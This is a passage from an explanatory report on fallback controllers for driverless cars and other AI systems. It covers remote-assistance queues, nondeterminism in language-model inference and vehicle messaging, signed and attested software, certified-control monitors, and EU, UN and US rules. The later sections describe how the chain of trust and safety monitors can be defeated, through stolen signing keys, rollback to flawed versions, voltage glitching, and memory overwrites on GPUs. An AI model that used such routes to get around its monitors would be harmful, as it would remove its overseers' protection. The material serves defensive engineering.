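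Prioritizing requests works only if the company knows which cars are in the way. A car's sensors may not detect a fire engine stuck three vehicles behind it, and in San Francisco the people who knew about the blockage were waiting on hold. City officials asked Waymo to connect its software to the "avoid the area" messages they send during emergencies, but at the March hearing Waymo's representative would not commit to this. A wrong ranking could also make an urgent case wait longer than if the assistants had taken requests in order.

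### One answer for a whole area

During a blackout, hundreds of cars send nearly the same request, so a company can answer it once for all of them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is probably the most effective way to handle traffic lights that have lost power, because more cars don't require more assistants.

Giving one answer for a whole region also spreads one person's mistake across the fleet. The wrong answer in Austin sent a single car past a school bus, but a wrong answer for a region could send hundreds of cars through junctions where they should have waited. Conditions also differ within a region. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, so the four-way-stop rule did not apply there. Each car must still check every junction for itself and ask for help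 if something looks different.

A response prepared for one kind of emergency may not help in another. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Telling cars to proceed "decisively", as Waymo did for dark traffic signals, could be dangerous if the water is deep.

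### Acting when no answer comes

Every car needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers in time. On the day of the blackout, Waymo's rule was to keep waiting. Waymo's letter to Markey says that if a car loses its connection completely, it can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A connected car that waits a very long time for an answer could therefore end up in a worse place than a car with no connection.

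A time limit would prevent this. If every car in the example acted on its own after one minute, at most 400 would be stopped at any time, instead of 660. But the right action when time runs out depends on what the car asked. At a dark signal, it might treat the junction as a four-way stop, as Waymo's cars had already done thousands of times that day. At a school bus, it should stay where it is however long the answer takes. At a blocked lane, it might turn round or pull over. If every car simply proceeded after a minute, the check would be useless in the cases where the car was right to be unsure.

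A car that pulled over before asking for help would do much less harm while it waited, provided there was space at the kerb. But even a well-parked car can't wait indefinitely. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of power and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The time limit on waiting therefore has to leave the car enough charge to reach a safe place.

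## How do signed and certified computers make a fallback reproducible?

Engineers approve a fallback after testing or analysing one particular program on one particular computer. When the fallback takes over months later, the vehicle may be running a different program, or it may be running the approved program and getting different results. Signatures and similar checks address the first problem. The second depends on how the computer does arithmetic, the order in which it handles messages and how long it takes.

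### Identical code, different results

Computers store most fractions only approximately. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.5, and adding 0.1 then gives 0.6. Suppose a fallback adds three hazard scores and brakes if the total exceeds 0.6. With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it brakes if it adds them in the first order but not in the second.

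The programmer may not have chosen that order, because some settings let the compiler rearrange additions to save time. Some processors can also multiply and add in a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. In two steps with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.61 leaves zero. A single step keeps the exact product, 5.6088, until after the subtraction, which leaves −0.0012. A rule that brakes when the result is negative would brake only on the computer that uses the single step.

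For a braking rule, such differences rarely matter. If the total falls just short of the threshold at one update, it will probably exceed it at the next, because the car is still approaching the obstacle. At 20 metres per second with ten updates a second, the car travels 2 metres during that delay, which a sensible margin covers. Rounding differences do more harm when a program feeds each result into the next calculation, as a language model does when it chooses each word based partly on the words before it.

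In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", even with the usual random choice of words switched off. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

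Thinking Machines Lab found that such differences arise because servers handle several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. It might compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) for a small batch and ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* for a large one. The same batch gives the same results every time, but users can't control how many other people are using the server. Many people instead blame graphics processors (GPUs), whose thousands of parallel calculations can finish in any order.

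### What repeatable language models cost

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. But on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, down from about 62%, in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. It still recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging.

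The slowdown can be greater on larger models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured one step of text generation for 32 requests. It took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 with a fixed order of addition. Their own system took 32.6 milliseconds. It adds dummy requests to make every batch the same size, so that the faster software always splits the sums the same way. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single user can slow down everyone else. When one of 11 requests in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the output of the whole batch fell by 56%.

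Some of these modes are also less repeatable than their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM, with two settings for each. On one Llama model, three of the four combinations passed every test. On a Gemma model, all four failed in every category of test, and in one category a vLLM setting produced matching numbers in only 5 of 384 comparisons. The modes are meant to give the same results for every batch size, but the Gemma model's results changed with the batch size, and also when the server split up a long prompt or reused earlier work.

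Qin and colleagues built a server with a machine-checked proof that these choices don't affect the results. The server rejects any configuration the proof doesn't cover, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than the ordinary modes.

A fallback in a car can avoid most of this overhead by running on its own processor, where its inputs are never batched with other users' requests. That isn't an option for a fallback that calls a language model on a shared server. Its developers might test it when the server is quiet and find that it behaves differently when the server is busy, which is also when the fallback is more likely to be needed.

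### Messages that arrive in a different order

A car's software usually consists of many programs that exchange messages, and small differences in timing can change what each program receives. In *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019) examined a demonstration brake assistant from AUTOSAR, a consortium that sets standards for car software. One program sends a camera frame about every 50 milliseconds, and others find the lane, detect vehicles and decide whether to brake. Each of these runs every 50 milliseconds and reads a buffer that holds only one item. A second frame overwrites the first if it arrives before the program runs.

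The researchers ran the same software on the same equipment 20 times. The error rate, which counted lost and mismatched inputs, ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%. The rate seemed to depend mainly on exactly when each program had started. At 20 frames a second, the best run had about one error every four and a half minutes and the worst had more than four a second. A developer who tested only the best run might have approved the software.

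In the researchers' repaired version, every message carries a timestamp, and each program handles messages in the order of their timestamps. To be sure that no earlier message is still on its way, the receiver waits until the time

*t* + *D* + *L* + *E*

where *t* is the timestamp, *D* the sender's deadline, *L* the longest possible delay in transmission and *E* the largest possible difference between the two computers' clocks. The program that finds the lane has a deadline of 25 milliseconds, transmission takes at most 5, and the programs share a clock. The next program therefore waits until 30 milliseconds after the timestamp. The delays for the whole chain add up to about 75 milliseconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 1.5 metres.

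If a program misses its deadline, the system now reports an error instead of silently losing a frame. A monitor can respond to that error by switching to the fallback. AUTOSAR's own feature for repeatable behaviour, the "deterministic client", covered only the work inside each program, not the messages between programs. According to *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026), later releases of the standard dropped the requirements for the deterministic client.

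The same problem affects ROS 2, a framework that many robots and experimental cars use to pass messages. In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on a benchmark that imitates driving software with 24 programs. The planner receives six kinds of input, which make 15 pairs. For 12 of these pairs, the share of times that one input arrived before the other changed by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three, the usual order reversed. When the researchers ran the same programs under Lingua Franca, a language that fixes the order of events, the order was identical in all 20 runs.

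Fixing the order made the average response slower. After start-up, the average delay from sensor to control signal ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds across runs in ordinary ROS 2, and was about 101 milliseconds in every run under Lingua Franca. But the longest delay was about 102 milliseconds in both. The braking calculation has to allow for the longest delay, so the slower average hardly matters for a fallback.

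During start-up, however, ordinary ROS 2 took up to 1.46 seconds to respond. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 29 metres in that time. A fallback should therefore be running before it is needed, even if the system ignores its commands until then.

The conversion to Lingua Franca doesn't work for every program. For example, the tool rejects two programs that can send messages on the same channel. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, in which every program reads its inputs and writes its outputs only at fixed times.

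### Guaranteeing the response time

A static schedule fixes in advance when each task runs. In each 10-millisecond cycle, a computer might spend 2 milliseconds reading the sensors, 3 running the monitor, 2 running the fallback and 1 sending the brake command, which leaves 2 milliseconds spare. The schedule works only if no task exceeds its slot. A task that normally takes 1 millisecond but takes 12 once in a million runs would break the schedule about once every three hours.

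Measurement can't rule out such a rare delay. In the pendulum experiment by Nesti's team, the longest measured loop took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, but more testing might have found a longer one. To prove a limit, engineers find the slowest path through the program. If a fallback checks at most 20 obstacles at 5 microseconds each and needs 50 microseconds for everything else, it can't take more than 150 microseconds. The limit of 20 then becomes part of the safety argument, because somebody has to decide which obstacles the program ignores when there are more than 20.

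Such proofs are hardest on fast, complicated processors, where the time for one instruction depends on what is in the processor's cache and on what the other cores are doing. They are harder still on GPUs. Doran (2022), in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, added two lists of numbers on a GPU 300 times and found that the running time varied, though the measurement included some work on the main processor. The GPU's scheduler controls what runs when, and the manufacturer may not fully document how. A slow, simple processor can therefore be the better choice for a fallback.

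Processors can also produce wrong results, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory. In a lockstep design, two processors run the same code at the same time while a circuit compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the circuit resets both processors. This catches hardware faults but not program errors, because those affect both processors in the same way. A mismatch between two processors also doesn't show which one is wrong, so designers who want the system to continue without a reset need at least three.

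Running everything twice on a GPU takes a lot of computation, so Doran expected designers to compare only the final results. An exact comparison requires repeatable arithmetic. If one processor calculates 0.6 and the other 0.6000000000000001, the comparison will report a fault even though both are working properly. Allowing a small difference avoids that false alarm but may let some real errors through.

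A correct program can still fail if the compiler translates it wrongly or the operating system lets another program overwrite its memory. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its code meets its specification, which includes keeping programs separate. Both proofs assume that the hardware works as documented.

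*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, cites figures for the work such proofs take. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years, or more than half a working day per line of code. At that rate, a fallback of 100 lines would take about three person-months and a driving program of a million lines would take more than 2,500 person-years. The effort doesn't actually grow in proportion to length, but the comparison explains why engineers try to verify only a small core.

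### Following one program into the car

Suppose a carmaker has approved version 12 of its braking program. To show that a particular car runs this version, it needs a chain of evidence from the source code to the car's memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe such a chain for a cloud computer that tests confidential AI models, and a car could use most of the same steps:

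1. **Repeatable build.** Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, bit for bit.
2. **Hash.** A standard formula reduces the file to a short number, often of 256 bits. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely.
3. **Signature.** The carmaker signs the hash with a secret key. The car holds the matching public key, with which it can check the signature but not create one.
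4. **Measured boot.** As the car's computer starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next one before passing control to it.
5. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report of these hashes with its own secret key. A checker compares them with the approved ones.
6. **Log.** The car records what the program received and what it did.

The first step connects the compiled file to source code that people can read. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that publishing the source code doesn't protect users if an attacker controls the computer that compiles it. An engineer could review a sound braking program while the compromised computer produced a file that never brakes. With a repeatable build, an independent laboratory can compile the source itself and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose the substitution by publishing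 a mismatch.

A learned fallback makes this step much harder. According to Hatta, recreating a trained model requires the code, data, settings, random numbers, software versions and hardware. Researchers have exactly reproduced the training of several models, but few developers attempt it. Doran trained the same network to recognise handwritten digits on two similar computers. The two versions were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Retraining a fallback from the same data therefore produces a new fallback, which needs its own tests and hash.

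In the measured boot, the computer needs to store only one number, however many layers it loads. It typically updates that number with the rule

*new value* = *H*(*old value*, *H*(*next program*))

where *H* is the hash formula. The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they loaded. If malicious software loads first, its hash is already part of the value, and it can't calculate an input that would restore the approved one. Measured boot only keeps a record. A related method, secure boot, refuses to run software without a valid signature. A car can use both.

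An attacker could still save a genuine report and present it again after changing the software. The checker therefore sends a new random number with each request, and the chip includes it in the signed report, so an old report will contain the wrong number.

### Replaying a decision

The log lets investigators run the program again to see why it braked. It has to contain everything that could affect the result: the sensor readings, the time each arrived, the program's internal state at the start and the exact software version. A simple fallback doesn't produce much data. A program that reads 50 numbers of 8 bytes each 100 times a second adds 144 megabytes an hour to the log.

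If the replay gives a different command from the one in the log, something outside the log affected the decision. If it gives the same command, investigators can see which rule applied. They can then change one reading at a time, or test a corrected rule on the same events. With such a log, investigators could determine, for example, whether the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped because they had lost their connection.

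Replays usually run on a laboratory computer rather than the one in the car, so the program has to behave the same way on both. *RSLCPP* (2026) tested a tool for repeatable ROS 2 simulations with 100 runs on each of several kinds of computer, 600 in total, and the final hashes were identical. Without the tool, a program that estimates a vehicle's movement from lidar data was fully repeatable on one processor but varied noticeably on two others, so tests on the first processor alone would have missed the variation.

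### What each kind of evidence establishes

People sometimes describe a computer as "trusted" because its software has a signature, its chip has produced an attestation or its manufacturer has a safety certificate. These are different claims:

| Evidence | What it establishes | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key approved this code | The computer is running other code |
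| Attestation | The computer loaded this code | An attacker changed the code in memory later |
| Certification | Assessors found that the developers followed a process or standard | The requirements left out icy roads |

A fallback can have a signature, an attestation and a proof of determinism and still be dangerous. The earlier 40-metre braking rule, for example, is unsafe at motorway speeds. A signature would confirm that the carmaker had approved the rule, and an attestation would confirm that the car had loaded it. Neither would help if spray covered the sensors or the command arrived a second late. A proof of determinism doesn't guarantee timing either. Qin and colleagues note that under their definition a system can be deterministic even if its answers are wrong or it never finishes.

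A safety certificate for a computing platform usually covers a particular version of a processor, operating system or compiler, used under stated conditions. Those conditions might require a carmaker to turn on memory error correction. If the carmaker adds a device driver or changes a compiler setting, the certificate may no longer apply. It also doesn't cover the fallback's own rules, which need a separate assessment.

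Assessors also have to consider the tools that produce the software. Doran gives the example of TensorFlow Lite, which runs neural networks on small devices. It needed Linux, and in 2022 neither had the approval that safety work requires. Exporting the network and converting it into C code looked more promising, because engineers can analyse C code with established tools. That would help show that the computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network gives the right answers.

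### Making the primary controller present its evidence

All these checks concern software, but a fallback can also fail because nobody notices that it is needed. Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't meet three requirements at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing every collision it could in a wide range of conditions. The last two require software that can interpret the road, and such software is too complicated to verify.

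In falling snow, some of a lidar's laser light bounces off snowflakes, which then look like nearby objects. A simple monitor might brake only if at least 10% of the measurements ahead are too close, but then it could miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view. With a lower threshold, it will stop for snow on an empty road. Software that filters out snow would solve this but make the monitor much more complex.

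Their alternative, certified control, gives the difficult work to the primary controller and makes it show its evidence:

1. The sensors sign their readings.
2. The primary controller proposes an action and selects readings that show it is safe.
3. It sends both to the monitor as a certificate.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and applies a simple test to the readings.
5. If the certificate fails, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

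To drive straight ahead, the controller must present lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance and cover the whole lane without large gaps. Each point is evidence that the laser beam met nothing on its way there. The controller can leave out points that it classifies as snow, but it can't invent points to fill the gaps, because it can't sign them. The signatures protect the readings much as the small verified component protected the list in Sha's sorting example.

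The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. When the controller filtered out the confetti correctly, the remaining lidar points still covered the lane and the monitor let the car continue. They then made the controller mistake thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, for snow. Removing those points left a gap, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The lidar monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller, even though the controller used no machine learning.

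The size of the permitted gap determines what the monitor can miss. With one setting, the certificate ruled out anything at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At 96 metres, it could therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A smaller gap requires more points, which take longer to check. The lidar also scanned in only 16 rows, so the certificate could not rule out a horizontal bar, such as a car-park barrier, lying between two of them.

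Lane markings are harder to certify than physical obstacles because they are a convention. The controller submits a camera image and the lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives, the monitor caught several errors by openpilot, a driver-assistance system that uses a neural network, but also rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which the researchers considered too slow for a real car.

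A reflection on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane marking, so the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines were on the ground. They imitated the barrier with a strip of tape on a raised platform, and the monitor rejected the tape. However, the monitor had to rely on the primary controller's estimate of where the ground was, so the trusted base had to include that part of the controller.

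Certified control suits the car blinded by spray because a controller without good readings can't produce a valid certificate, even if it rates the road as clear with high confidence. The monitor can therefore reject the controller's output without working out what went wrong. But a signature only identifies the sensor that produced a reading and doesn't guarantee that the reading is accurate. The signature would also have to cover the time of the reading, or a faulty controller could submit a genuine one from a minute earlier, when the road was empty. If the certificate fails, the car still needs a fallback that can act without the missing evidence.

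### Where the chain can break

The lowest layers of software come from the chip's manufacturer, which usually keeps the source code secret. Nobody else can rebuild them, so the carmaker has to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues think it offers some protection that every customer gets the same layers, because this makes it hard to single out a victim. But it also means that one flaw in that code would affect every car in a robotaxi fleet.

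Secret keys are another weak point. Someone who steals the carmaker's signing key can sign a program that never brakes, and every car will accept it. Someone who extracts the secret from a chip can produce false attestations. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips that would accept an update only if several parties named in advance approve it. Similarly, a carmaker and an independent laboratory could each hold a key. A thief would then need both keys, but an urgent safety fix would also have to wait for both parties to approve it.

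An attacker may not need a stolen key if an old version has a useful flaw. Suppose version 11 of the braking program ignores motorcycles. Its signature is still valid after the carmaker releases version 12, so an attacker could reinstall it. Devices with rollback protection prevent this by storing the lowest version number they will accept and refusing anything older. This also stops the carmaker from returning to version 11 if version 12 turns out to be worse. It has to re-sign the old code and release it as version 13, while the cars keep running version 12.

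Someone with physical access to a chip can defeat the signature check itself. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that briefly disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. The attack requires skill and time with the device, so it is less of a threat to a guarded data centre than to a car parked on the street.

Attestation also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If the computer allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program a minute later, and the earlier report would still look correct. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on GPUs, where existing attestation checks a program before it starts. An attacker could then send the running program an oversized input that overwrites part of its memory and makes it jump to a different instruction, and the hash of the original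 file would still match.

An attacker could also make a robot unsafe without changing any of its programs. A robot may carry several approved neural networks for different tasks. If an attacker makes it load the wrong one in place of its obstacle detector, the robot might report "no obstacle" almost all the time, even though the network's hash is on the approved list. Lindenmeier and colleagues built a system that records the path the main program takes as it runs and which GPU program each part of it starts. A separate safety monitor compares these records with what the developers intended and can slow or stop the robot. The system still relies on the operating system and GPU drivers being uncompromised, and it doesn't cover attacks that inject entirely new code.

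A rule-based fallback on a simple processor avoids the GPU problems. It still depends on that processor's firmware and keys, but it has much less software to attack.

### When a check fails on the road

A car that fails a check while parked should not start, but shutting down after a failed check while moving could cause a crash. If the computer takes half a second to reset, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres with nothing controlling it. The car should run its full checks and install updates while it is parked, and any computer that might reset during a trip needs a backup that takes over until it restarts.

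The right response also depends on which computer fails the check. If the fallback's software doesn't match the approved version but the primary controller is working, the car can still drive but has lost its protection, so the primary controller should take it to the nearest safe place without delay. If the primary controller's software doesn't match, the fallback should take over at once, because someone else may be controlling the primary controller. If neither matches, the car needs a simpler mechanism, such as a separate circuit that applies the brakes with a fixed force.

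A check can also fail when nothing is wrong with the car. Losing contact with the attestation server is not evidence that the car's software has changed, so a car that can't reach the server should finish its trip if its last successful check was recent. If the operator publishes the wrong list of approved hashes, every car in the fleet will fail the check at the same time. If the rule is then to stop in the lane, one clerical error could block a city's roads, as the stoppage in Wuhan did.

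## What do laws and standards require?

None of the main laws and standards for AI systems, driverless cars and aircraft requires a fallback to follow fixed rules. Regulators usually specify an outcome, such as a car stopping if its driver doesn't respond, and let the developer choose the technology. A learned fallback is therefore often legal, but its developer has to convince an assessor that it works, which is easier if the fallback is simple.

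### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets design requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override the system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

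The safe state depends on the system. A lender can halt its credit-scoring software and let applications wait for an employee. But halting an AI system that keeps an electricity network within safe limits could cause a blackout unless another controller takes over. Article 14 therefore in effect requires a fallback for such a system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions fallbacks directly but makes them optional. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers "may" achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt the system when something is abnormal or the system operates outside predetermined boundaries. A monitor with a fallback fits that description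 whether the fallback is rule-based or learned.

Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. This requirement is weaker than determinism, because a language model that words its answers differently on a busy server could still be equally accurate. Providers must also protect the system against unauthorised changes. Signatures and attestation would help them show that they have done so, but the article doesn't require them or a certified computer.

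Neither article specifies how much time a person should have to intervene. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They warn that a person "in the loop" may be there only to tick a box, in a process not designed to respect their judgement. They distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and corrects them. A fuel-injection pump, for example, works too fast for human oversight, so engineers control it with programmed limits. A stop button for such a pump would comply with the wording of Article 14 but prevent few failures.

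For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Waymo could also have two people separately confirm answers to questions about school buses, though this would take extra staff time.

These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have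 their own EU safety rules, but regulators must take the requirements into account when they write those rules.

### The ten-second rule for Level 3 cars

UN Regulation 157 is much more precise. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, the kind of Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold. It took effect in 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it must do the following:

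1. It asks the driver to take over, and keeps driving while it waits.
2. Within four seconds, it strengthens the warning and adds one that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request.
4. It slows the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

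The system may skip the wait after a severe failure. If a crash is imminent, it must make an emergency manoeuvre itself. It must also prompt the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt.

Ten seconds is therefore the minimum wait before an ordinary fallback, not an estimate of how long every driver needs. The regulation combines hand-over and fallback in the way the earlier comparison supported, so the car still stops if the driver never responds.

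At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres during the fixed period and another 35 while braking, about 200 in total. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres and then 163, or 524 in total. Sensors may not detect an obstacle that far ahead, so the emergency manoeuvre matters more at high speed.

The original regulation also required the car to slow down within its lane, which could leave it stopped in front of fast traffic. In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum updated its older rules to suit vehicles without driver controls. The Council of the EU had listed Regulation 157 among the many regulations that the forum might amend then.

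### The UN's rules for driverless cars

The UN forum adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, but the vote alone does not bind any manufacturer. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements.

One version is a global technical regulation. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that member countries should then start adding some or all of it to their own law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

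The other version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

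Both UN versions require a fallback. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, describes two kinds of driving feature. The first relies on a "fallback user", and the system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The second must work without a fallback user. The rules don't prescribe a technology for either kind, but the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

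Two months before the vote, experts were still arguing about where the car should stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to guidance that let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard. It proposed that features with and without a fallback user should both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This is stricter than accepting any stop, though a car only has to "aim" for such a place. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a May amendment, lists a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table about the fallback. At that rate, the car blinded by spray would take 7.5 seconds and 113 metres to stop, instead of 6 seconds and 90 metres.

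Japan's representative explained in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* that the new rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service and a "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

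A safety case can cover problems that a test of one car would miss, such as 500 cars losing their connection at once, but only if the manufacturer or assessor thinks of them. Cruise could have written a convincing case for pulling over after a collision, with excellent evidence about the manoeuvre, without considering that someone might be under the car.

Manufacturers must also install a recorder for safety-related data. The May amendment specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a driver ignored a request to take over and the car crashed ten seconds later, images timed from the crash would begin three seconds after the request, so investigators would need other data to find out what prompted the request. These details may still change. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to let the working group keep amending both versions.

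### American measures on robotaxis

The United States has no federal performance standard for driverless cars, and therefore none for their fallbacks. On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on a performance standard for driverless cars. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the law requires this standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms.

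That makes some fallback requirements much easier to write than others. "Stop within 120 metres if the main computer fails" is objective because anyone can measure the distance. "Stop in the safest available place" is not objective, although the choice of place was what mattered in Wuhan and in the Cruise accident. For the same reason, the United States may struggle to turn the UN rules it voted for into a domestic standard.

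In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) warned of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told developers to prioritize fixing this and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

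The letter created no new requirement, but NHTSA said it would use its existing enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety problems unsolved. NHTSA also treats a car in the way of an ambulance as a danger to the public, whether or not the car hits anything. A developer therefore can't assume that a fallback has succeeded just because the car has stopped.

Three weeks later, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on the performance standard. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency is also revising its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The revision will cover emergency services, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, three areas in which robotaxis have had serious failures. Senator Markey's office (2026) had asked the agency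 in March to investigate remote assistance because companies' standards for their staff varied widely. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists the guidance's status as a topic for a December workshop.

Exemptions may give NHTSA a quicker way to influence fallbacks. A company needs one to sell or commercially operate a car that doesn't meet safety standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA now attaches operating conditions to exemptions, which it can change later, and has let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 such cars a year for two years. Before letting a fleet expand, it could, for example, require evidence that the cars leave the traffic lane after losing their connection. But this would not affect companies whose cars have ordinary controls and need no exemption.

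Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress after NHTSA's letter, that would go further by requiring emergency hotlines, geofencing and enforceable performance standards. With geofencing, an operator could keep its cars out of a marked area, such as the streets around a fire. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that federal standards should also test what a car does by default when its confidence drops. It also argues that regulators should know which actions a remote assistant can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. Such limits would be easier to test objectively than the quality of an assistant's judgement.

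Texas has acted sooner. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new state regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A 2025 state law also makes companies certify that their driverless cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. A car that stops in a live lane could comply unless the state interprets that term strictly. The state's rules may also be temporary, since NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace the current patchwork of state rules.

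### China after Wuhan

China responded to the Wuhan stoppage by freezing new robotaxi permits until July. The freeze limits how many cars can fail at once, but it doesn't specify what a car should do when it loses its connection.

China's national rules for automated driving could do that. China's representative told a UN meeting that the rules follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to a report catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs. She described them before the stoppage, so they did not begin as a response to it.

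### Standards for aircraft and industrial equipment

Technical standards come closer than laws to describing a particular design. They are generally voluntary, but regulators can accept compliance as evidence of safety, and customers can require it in a contract.

ASTM F3269 is a standard for runtime assurance, which ASTM published for drones in 2017 and later extended to other aircraft. Engineers have to show that the monitor, the switch and any fallbacks, which the standard calls recovery functions, are reliable enough for the hazard. The standard doesn't require recovery functions to be rule-based. A small neural network could qualify in principle, but conventional control laws are much easier to justify.

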